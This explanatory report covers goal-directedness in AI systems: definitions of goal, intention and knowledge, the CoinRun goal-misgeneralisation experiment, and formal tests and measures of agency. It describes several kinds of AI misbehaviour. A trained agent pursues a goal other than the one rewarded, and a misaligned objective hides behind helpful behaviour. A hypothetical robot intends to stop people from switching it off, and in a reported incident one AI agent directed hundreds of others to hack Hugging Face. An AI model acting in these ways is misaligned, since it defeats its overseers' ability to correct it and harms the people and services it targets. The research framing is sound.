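# Goal-directedness in AI systems, and whether a system needs goals to produce knowledge

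## What do "goal", "intention" and "knowledge" mean here?

A system is goal-directed to the extent that an outcome it steers towards explains its behaviour. For example, a person trying to catch a train takes another route when a road is blocked. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether software is also goal-directed, how to measure this, and whether software could do useful intellectual work without being goal-directed. This matters for safety because a machine that pursues an outcome may come to work against people who want a different one. An AI that could do science without pursuing any outcome might be much safer. Much of the disagreement depends on definitions, because "goal" and "knowledge" each have several meanings.

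A weather model takes measurements of the atmosphere and computes the chance of rain tomorrow. It seems safe to say that the model doesn't want anything, because nothing in the computation depends on whether anyone would welcome rain, and a forecast of 80% doesn't make rain more likely.

A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, is a harder case. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes it as taking in a portion of text and producing a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might follow. If it is given the first half of a begging letter, it will probably continue the begging. The desire expressed in the letter belongs to its imagined writer, and attributing a desire to the model requires further argument.

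A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, reads the results and picks its next step. Suppose a user asks it whether a drug lowers blood pressure. If the first dataset is useless, the agent looks for another. We could predict that switch fairly well by assuming that the agent wants to find out whether the drug works. But the user supplied the question and a company trained the model to finish such tasks, so it is unclear whether the want belongs to the agent, the user or the company.

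### Five things people call a goal

The company that built the research agent had a purpose, perhaps to sell answers to medical questions. A designer's purpose exists in people's minds. Even a rain gauge was designed for a purpose, so knowing a device's purpose tells us very little about how it works. A comment under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, makes this point about a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a table of stored moves. Those moves were chosen from all the possible ones for some purpose, but that purpose need not be internal to the program.

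The training objective is the score used to adjust a model during training. For a base model, this is average surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name two main drivers of learning in general-purpose systems: predicting how truncated texts continue, and giving answers that human labellers will like. Levine adds a newer stage, in which developers train models by rewarding maths and coding answers that a program can check. After training, the model can run without anything computing the score, and any remaining influence of the objective comes through the numbers that training set in the network.

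An instruction in the prompt, such as the question about the drug, can change while the network stays the same. The instruction doesn't have to come from a person. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and Levine notes that another AI agent gave them that goal.

The system may also have an internal state that represents a target outcome and governs which action it picks. This is a claim about mechanism, so if it is true of the research agent, an engineer who found and altered that state should see the agent pursue a different outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to care about internal states. A system with a misaligned internal objective can look competent and even helpful, because helpful behaviour also serves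 that objective, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable.

Finally, an observer can ascribe a goal to a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Levine remarks that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that findings of goal-directedness show only how well an observer's formal model fits the system.

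It is easy to ascribe goals to a system, and two technical terms help to explain why. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chess program's policy may come from a search through possible continuations, or from a network that outputs a move directly. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the policy with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is under that policy.

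Fitting a utility function to a system does not show that the system has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out this argument and attributes it to Shah. A rock, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which the rock lies still and 0 to all others.

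Because *goal* could mean many things, this report uses the word alone only for an outcome in the world that a system steers towards, where the system would act differently if its actions led to a different outcome. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly describes goal-directed as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". An instruction can become a goal in this sense if the agent steers by it. A training objective can too, but it won't necessarily.

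### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration that a learned target can differ from the training objective is a game-playing agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to a numerical reward. In their game, CoinRun, the agent started at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. It earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

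After training, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so learning the intended goal, getting the coin, brought no higher score.

Counting how often the agent collected the coin would have hidden most of this, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

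There is less evidence about whether the agent contains a representation of the end of the level. The network had two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic assigned the highest value to positions just beside the wall, yet the actor went straight through it on all 114 occasions when it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", and neither fits "get the coin", so the agent may not have a single goal.

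Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's objective mostly from its behaviour, and they state that they do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model has itself learned to run an optimisation process. Their result does show that rewarding one thing can produce competent pursuit of another. It also suggests that what the agent learns to pursue depends on which possible goals the training levels leave open. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the mismatch. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment, training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in it.

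### Intention

Intending an outcome requires more than having a goal. Someone intends an outcome when bringing it about is their reason for acting. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the American Psychological Association's description of human goal-directed behaviour, which includes "purposeful and deliberate actions". Requiring a reason separates the outcomes an agent intends from those it merely causes. A research agent that runs a large simulation uses a lot of electricity, and may even predict the bill in its notes, but it doesn't run the simulation in order to use electricity.

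The coin agent shows how evidence for a goal can fall well short of supporting an intention. Its movement through the level is organised enough that we can predict what it will do next by assuming it is heading for the right-hand end. But the experiment cannot show whether reaching the end is its *reason* for jumping over a pit, in any sense stronger than that prediction.

### Three senses of knowledge

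The most modest sense of knowledge is calibrated prediction. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of "30%" every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. Forecasters therefore use scores that also reward telling wet days from dry ones. A score for probability forecasts is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual beliefs. Under the logarithmic rule (natural logarithms), someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.61 for reporting 70% and 0.76 for reporting 90%.

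A base model's training objective is a rule of this kind. Let $r$ be the true distribution of human writing and $s$ the distribution that the model produces. Levine shows that the average surprise splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[-\log s(x)] = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s).$$

The term $H(r)$ is the unpredictability of human writing, which the model cannot affect. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $s$ approximates $r$. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so a model gets the best possible score when its probabilities exactly match those of human writing. But the model is predicting text, which can be false. If most writers repeat a myth about some medicine, a base model that gives the myth a high probability has predicted well, and anyone who reads its output as medical advice will form a false belief.

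A true explanation requires more than accurate prediction, because it gives the reason something happens and therefore implies what would happen if things were different. Levine gives the example that seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a machine need not. A predictor whose data only includes smoke and fire together can make excellent forecasts and still wrongly predict a fire when someone turns on a smoke machine.

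The remaining sense is a stored record that can guide action, such as a map, a laboratory notebook, a database, or perhaps the weights of a network. A record can go unused for years, and it can also mislead. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's goal is harmless, but its map is wrong. Such a map guides action but isn't knowledge, because a record has to be accurate as well as usable to count as knowledge.

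All three senses have a standard of success. Forecasts should match frequencies, explanations should be true, and records should be reliable enough to act on. People sometimes also call that standard a goal ("prediction aims at truth"), which causes much confusion, because something can be accurate or inaccurate without steering towards accuracy, as a thermometer is.

### Where the question came from

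The modern argument goes back to an exchange on the discussion site LessWrong. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique there of the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from advanced AI. One objection in Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints that part, uses Google Maps as its example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, while an agent would calculate in the same way and then carry out the result. Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" something.

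Karnofsky was partly answering an older claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that even a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky argued that such a system must plan how to acquire knowledge and pick out good answers from an enormous space of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software picks out good answers all the time.

In posts from 2018, Shah asked what "goal-directed" means. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he compared two tic-tac-toe programs that make identical moves, one by searching ahead from the rules and the other by looking moves up in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program plays to lose. Shah argued that when we say a system has a goal, we are predicting what it will do in situations like this that we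 haven't yet observed. He admitted that he had no theory for excluding contrived goals such as "pick actions that start with the letter A". A follow-up, Shah (2019), *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, extended the discussion to safety, and in 2021 Adam Shimi and colleagues published a literature review of intuitions about the term.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of knowledge without goals when they proposed a "Scientist AI" built for "*understanding* rather than pursuing goals". They claim that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Their problem is harder than Karnofsky's because he relied on programs in which programmers can separate the step that scores an action from the step that executes it. A trained network may not have this separation, and after the coin experiment we can't assume that it will pursue what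 its makers scored, or that it will pursue nothing.

### The questions inside "does knowledge need goals?"

Read one way, the question has a dull answer. Nearly every instrument has a designer's purpose and every trained network has a training objective, so in those senses most machine-made knowledge does have a goal somewhere behind it. That leaves open whether the machine steers towards anything. The harder questions are these:

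- Can a process with no intentions produce knowledge, and does the answer change between a calibrated forecast and a true explanation?
- Does a system that already holds information need a goal, in the strict sense of an outcome it steers towards, to use that information well? And how much must a system know before it can pursue a goal reliably?
- When information is missing, does choosing what to look at next require a preference about the world, or would a preference for less uncertainty do?
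- Does a long research problem, with dead ends and changes of plan, require a system that steers towards the solution?
- If engineers train a predictor on a proper scoring rule and nothing else, could it still acquire a goal that nobody scored?

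## When does a system count as pursuing a goal?

Researchers use at least five definitions of goal pursuit, and whether an ordinary machine counts as pursuing a goal can depend on which one is used. Four machines make good test cases: a thermostat, a chess engine that searches ahead, a classifier and a base model. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and the one here takes a medical scan and outputs the probability that it shows a tumour. In each case, the question is whether the finished machine pursues a goal when it runs, apart from the company that sells it and the process that trained it, though some of the definitions make these hard to separate.

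### Correcting errors

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied purpose to feedback. On this view, a purposeful machine detects the gap between the current state of things and a target, and acts to close it. The idea became part of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) summarize the cybernetic view as the idea that "an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective".

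A thermostat easily meets the criterion. If the room is at 18°C and the dial is set to 20°C, it heats the room until the gap is gone. A chess engine meets the criterion if we read it a little loosely. When an unexpected reply ruins its plan, the engine searches again from the new position, but it tracks an estimate of its prospects, which isn't quite a distance to checkmate. The classifier fails because its outputs don't feed back into its inputs. A base model does have a loop, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, but nothing compares the growing text with a target, so the loop never corrects an error. Both networks had error-correcting feedback during training, but it stops when training ends.

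This definition includes too much. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, and it is hard to explain why that isn't closing a gap. Alex Flint seems to include the marble deliberately in a 2020 definition, under which any part of the world that reliably heads for one of a few end states is an optimising system. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Flint also proposed that we should be able to redirect the system, as we do when we turn the dial to 15°C. That doesn't single out the agent either, because changing almost any part changes where things end up, just as reshaping the bowl makes the marble settle somewhere else.

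### Maximising a utility function

Economists and game theorists usually describe an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. As Shah objected, that alone excludes nothing, and there is a simple recipe for building a function that any given system maximises. Take any system that follows a fixed rule $\pi$, and score each possible history $h$ of what it sees and does:

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ picks}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

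The utility function $u$ assigns 1 when the system follows its rule and 0 when it departs from it, so the system maximises $u$ perfectly. The same construction works for a thermostat, a broken thermostat and a robot that only twitches. It can't help us predict a system's behaviour, because we have to know everything the system does before we can write $u$ down.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way round this result, and describes two. One is to penalise complicated utility functions. "Win the game" is short, while a function that reproduces an erratic player's moves may have to list every one of them. The penalty removes many of the contrived cases but not the rock, because "lie still" is even shorter than "win the game". The rock's goal is superfluous because "it doesn't move" is just as short and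 predicts just as well. A complexity penalty therefore also needs a comparison with a description that doesn't mention a goal.

The other repair is to make utility depend only on variables that exclude the system's own actions, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their own measure. These variables could be the room's temperature for a thermostat, or the result of the game for a chess engine. If the robot's twitches change nothing else, no utility function over the rest of the world gives twitching a higher value than keeping still.

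This works only if the investigator chooses the variables well. The sequence of positions in a chess game reveals every move, so a utility function that may depend on the whole sequence can also depend on the actions that were meant to be excluded. Restricting it to the final result prevents this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when the variables include a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model against the text it outputs would tell us little. They also note that when the investigator leaves out the variable that actually guides the system's behavior, the system looks less goal-directed than it is.

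With both repairs in place, the thermostat and the chess engine still pass, because "keep the room near 20°C" and "win" are short and concern something beyond the machine's own outputs. Whether the classifier passes depends on what we count as an outcome. "The output fits the scan" is a simple thing to maximise, and it depends on the patient as well as on the output. An accurate classifier maximises it if a correct answer counts as an outcome, but the classifier has no candidate goal if only changes in the patient or the hospital count. The base model fails because there is no true continuation for it to match when it continues a text, and it affects only its own writing.

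### Agent or device?

Dennett's intentional stance already includes the comparison we need for the rock. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and we use whichever stance is more useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that choice into a calculation. They describe a device directly by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. To describe an agent, they specify a goal and work out what a roughly rational system pursuing it would do.

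The calculation starts with a list of device rules and a list of goals. $M_d$ is the average probability that the device rules give to the behaviour we observed, and $M_g$ is the average that the goals give to it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule yields

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Averaging has the same effect as a complexity penalty. A long list of device rules can fit nearly any behaviour, but each rule has little weight, so averaging favours a short list of goals that predicts equally well. In the most general version, each rule's starting weight halves for every extra bit in its description.

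The researchers tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, and there were four possible goals, one for each balloon. They scored each description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower is better. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 11.3 and the device description 18.2, odds of over 900 to 1 for an agent. The agent description also scored better on a clumsy path that took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description scored 20.1 and the agent description 45.6. The rule "turn right at a wall" describes that path without attributing to the triangle a desire to avoid walls.

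One path went towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent could have only one goal, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description scored 64.5, which is better because lower scores indicate a better fit. When the researchers allowed goals to change along the way, the agent description scored 30.3, better than the device description. So the verdict on the same path reversed when the observer considered one more kind of agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

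They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", since "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They classify a chess engine as an agent, even if it doesn't search. Their example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level by reacting to the board. Describing the network as a device means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its behavior well.

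The classifier, like the thermostat, seems to be a borderline case. To an observer who knows the right answers, "it gives the right answer" and "it wants to give the right answer" are equally short and predict the same outputs. With a base model, whether assuming a goal helps us predict the output depends on the text. If the model is continuing a begging letter, assuming that the writer wants money will help us predict the next paragraph. But that goal disappears if we change the prompt to a recipe, so it belongs to the letter's imagined writer.

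Kenton and colleagues make two objections to this approach. First, if a system has only one choice to make, such as left or right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal could not shorten it. Second, if we compare systems only by what they do, we can mistake luck for purpose. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and we could not tell it from a valve that somebody was operating if we looked only at the water.

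### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, but a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse should start choosing left.

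The mouse should also switch if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese. Changing the ice then no longer affects what the mouse does, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm that, under stated assumptions, uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

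The thermostat fails this test. Suppose an engineer wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As Levine explains, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner when the temperature drops, which cools the room further. The thermostat held the room at 20°C only as long as turning its output on warmed the room. Its designers would have noticed the change and built something else, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally doesn't adapt.

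A chess engine that searches adapts if someone gives it the new rules. It doesn't have to discover the change for itself, because the definition assumes that the system knows about it. The engine can use this knowledge because it computes the consequences of a move from the rules. The thermostat has no way to take in such knowledge, and neither does a network that maps positions straight to moves. AlphaGo's policy network therefore fails this definition, though it counts as an agent by the previous one.

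The classifier also fails, because its outputs would stay the same if doctors began to operate on the patients with low scores instead of high ones. A base model has frozen weights too, but if its prompt includes the information that things have changed, the text it writes will often change. We could call this a new policy, adopted on learning the news, or the same policy applied to a different input. The definition doesn't settle which it is, because someone first has to choose which facts belong to the set-up and which are inputs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a modeller includes. One of their examples is a reinforcement learner with an actor and a critic, the same two parts that the coin agent had. A detailed model represents it as two agents, a critic that tries to predict reward and an actor that tries to follow the critic's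 advice, while a coarser model represents it as one agent that seeks reward.

The test can still reveal influence that a design seemed to rule out. Some researchers had proposed training a content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted to the content differently, the model would differ, and so would the recommendations. The recommender and the process used to build it, taken together, therefore adapt to how the recommender influences people.

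*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", to make clear that it implies nothing about conscious experience. Of the five definitions, this one is the closest to a goal in the strict sense.

### Preferring one outcome to another

Bengio and colleagues treat a goal as a preference that breaks a symmetry, making the system favour one of two outcomes it would otherwise treat equally. They want a predictor whose outputs follow from the evidence and contain no such preference.

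The tumour classifier shows what this means in numbers. Suppose that 30% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. Trained on the ordinary logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, the classifier does best by outputting 0.30. Now suppose that the hospital thinks a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and counts every tumour case double in training. The average penalty for an output $q$ becomes

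$$L(q)=-2(0.3)\ln q-0.7\ln(1-q).$$

The average loss is lowest where $0.6/q=0.7/(1-q)$, which gives $q=0.6/1.3$, or about 0.46. The average loss there is 0.90, compared with 0.97 for outputting the true frequency. The output has moved by 16 percentage points because somebody cared more about one kind of error, although nothing about the patients has changed.

It is less obvious that the weighted classifier now has a goal. Anyone who knows about the double weight can undo it, since $q/(2-q)$ turns 0.46 back into 0.30. Counting each tumour case double also has exactly the same effect as putting each tumour scan into the training data twice. An unweighted classifier trained at a hospital where 46% of such scans show tumours would output the same number and be perfectly calibrated there, so whether the output is biased depends on which population we compare it with. The classifier also doesn't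 steer toward biopsies, since its outputs would stay the same if higher ones stopped leading to biopsies. The double weight shows that the designers' preference can affect the outputs of a system that has no goal in the strict sense, which matters to anyone who relies on the number.

By the symmetry definition, the thermostat has a goal because it favours 20°C over 15°C, and the chess engine has one because it favours winning over losing. The ordinary classifier has no goal. A base model's training objective is also symmetrical, because it penalises an unexpected happy ending as much as an equally unexpected sad one. Further training on human approval breaks the symmetry by rewarding some texts over others. But this only describes what the training objective favours, and a trained system can end up pursuing something else, as the coin agent did.

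### Would it have acted otherwise?

An agent that pursues a goal doesn't intend every effect of pursuing it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed a formal account of intention, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. By the central test, she intends to make them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

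In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the garage is worth £10,000 to him and the insurer pays £15,000, so burning it leaves him £5,000 better off. If he would get the payment whether or not he burned the garage, he would be £15,000 better off leaving it alone and would have no reason to light the fire. He therefore intends to get the payment. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, because he would gain nothing by leaving the garage alone. So he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

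In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent chose and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The agent intends outcome $o$ if there is some $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U\mid o\text{ guaranteed}].$$

The full definition covers actions taken for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and none of these reasons alone would be enough. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set because the other outcomes are enough without it.

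Under this definition, an agent also intends the means to its goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already in the machine. If its plan includes stopping people from switching it off before the coffee arrives, it intends that too, for the same reason. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a man on his way to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running someone over.

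The revision was necessary because the earlier definition required an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues consider a recommender that maximises viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but one it can't influence. By their reading of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender intends the viewing only when the user is asleep. Under the revised definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence, so the recommender intends the viewing only when the user is awake.

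All this assumes we know the agent's utility function and beliefs. When we don't, Ward and colleagues propose watching whether the system changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed. They apply this test to the coin agent. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition when the system behaves optimally under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain, but few real systems are known to meet these conditions.

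Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model intended to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make the user say "banana", the model gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple".

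Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

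A deeper problem with putting the guarantee into the prompt is that a thermostat passes this kind of test. If a second heater holds the room at 20°C, the thermostat stops calling for heat. Its output changes because the outcome is secure, but it still follows the same rule, "heat below 20°C". The formal definition compares policies, so the thermostat doesn't meet it. But GPT-4's weights also stayed the same when the prompt changed, and Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to language models. A base model can pass in the same loose sense. If we add a line to the begging letter saying the money has already arrived, the model will probably continue with thanks, but the intention is still the imagined writer's.

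The chess engine is the clearest case because we can treat the results of its search as its beliefs. When it sacrifices its queen to achieve checkmate, it intends the checkmate and not the loss of the queen. If it were going to lose the queen whatever it played, the other moves would look no better than before, so it would still choose the sacrifice. If checkmate were certain whatever it played, every move would be equally good, so it would have no reason to prefer the sacrifice.

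The chess engine passes every test, and it is probably the kind of machine most people who write these definitions have in mind. The disputes concern systems that react without computing consequences. A thermostat has a goal if correcting errors is enough, but not if a system must be able to cope with new wiring. For a base model, the answer often depends on whether we count a change of prompt as a change of policy.

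| Test | Thermostat | Chess engine that searches | Classifier | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback corrects error | Yes | Yes, loosely | No | No |
| Maximises a simple utility function of something beyond its own actions | Yes | Yes | Only if a correct answer counts as an outcome | No |
| An agent description predicts it better than a device description | Borderline | Yes | Borderline | Depends on the text |
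| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | Yes, given the new rules | No | Only if a response to the prompt counts |
| Favours one outcome over another | Yes | Yes | No, unless one class counts for more | No |
| Intends the outcome | By its output yes, by its rule no | Yes | No | By its output sometimes, by its weights no |

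## How can goal-directedness be measured?

Most of the tests so far give a yes or a no, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. A mouse that reaches the cheese eight times out of ten looks more goal-directed than one that wanders at random, and less so than one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure this degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is trying to bring about a particular outcome. The goal here is an outcome that the system steers towards. The score doesn't depend on what the designers wanted or what training rewarded, and a high score doesn't show that the system intends the outcome.

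### Scoring a mouse

In one example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left square or the right, and the mouse can tell which. An investigator first chooses a decision variable, here which way the mouse goes, and a target variable, here whether it gets the cheese. The investigator also picks a utility function over the target, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

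The investigator next works out how a mouse that wanted the cheese would behave at each level of skill, measured by expected utility, which ranges from −1 if the mouse always goes the wrong way to +1 if it always goes toward the cheese. For each level, the investigator takes the policy with the most entropy, a measure of randomness. At an 80% success rate, that policy goes toward the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. A mouse could also reach 80% by never missing the cheese on the right and missing it 40% of the time on the left, but wanting cheese is no reason to be better at finding it on one side.

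When there is a single decision, the policies built this way all have the same form. The probability of option $d$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]$ is the expected utility of that option and $\beta$ says how reliably the agent picks the better one. At $\beta=0$ the mouse flips a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. The 80% policy has $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, or 4 to 1. When a task has several moves, the exponent also includes the value of the choices that come later.

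Finally, the investigator checks how well the best of these policies predicts what the mouse really does, compared with guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\ln\pi^*(D\mid o_D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from the previous step, $o_D$ is what the mouse observes before decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its score is

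$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln\tfrac12=-0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

The score is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, because the model predicts every move with certainty, which makes the first term zero.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese in eight of ten runs. That record is about 6.9 times as likely from a cheese-seeker that succeeds 80% of the time as from a mouse that flips a coin. Ten successes out of ten would be 1,024 times as likely from a perfect cheese-seeker as from a coin-flipper.

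However, this score only measures how much better the goal predicts behavior than chance does. The lopsided mouse that never misses cheese on the right also scores 0.19, even though "it wants cheese and tends to turn right" would predict its behavior better. Orseau's comparison of agents with devices requires the goal to predict behavior better than a mechanical description does.

We often don't know what a system might be optimising, but we can choose a target, try every utility function over it and keep the highest score. For the mouse there are effectively only three functions, since it can like cheese, dislike it or be indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it until it best predicts the behaviour. This search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

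### What they proved about the score

Multiplying a utility function by ten, or adding five to every outcome's utility, changes neither the agent's preferences nor the new measure's score. Rescaling can change the score under the older method it was adapted from. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the older method gives an average log-probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled utilities. The new measure avoids this because it fits $\beta$ to the behaviour, so doubling the utilities only halves the best $\beta$.

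The score ranges from zero, for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, to the sum of $\ln n_D$ over all decisions, for a system that follows the only optimal policy. One choice between two options can therefore yield at most 0.69 nats, while ten such choices can yield up to 6.9. A longer task gives a system more opportunity to show that it has a goal, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't necessarily mean that the system is more single-minded than one tested on a shorter task.

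The third result is that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. If forecasts don't affect the weather, a weather model scores zero for steering towards rain, however often it predicts rain.

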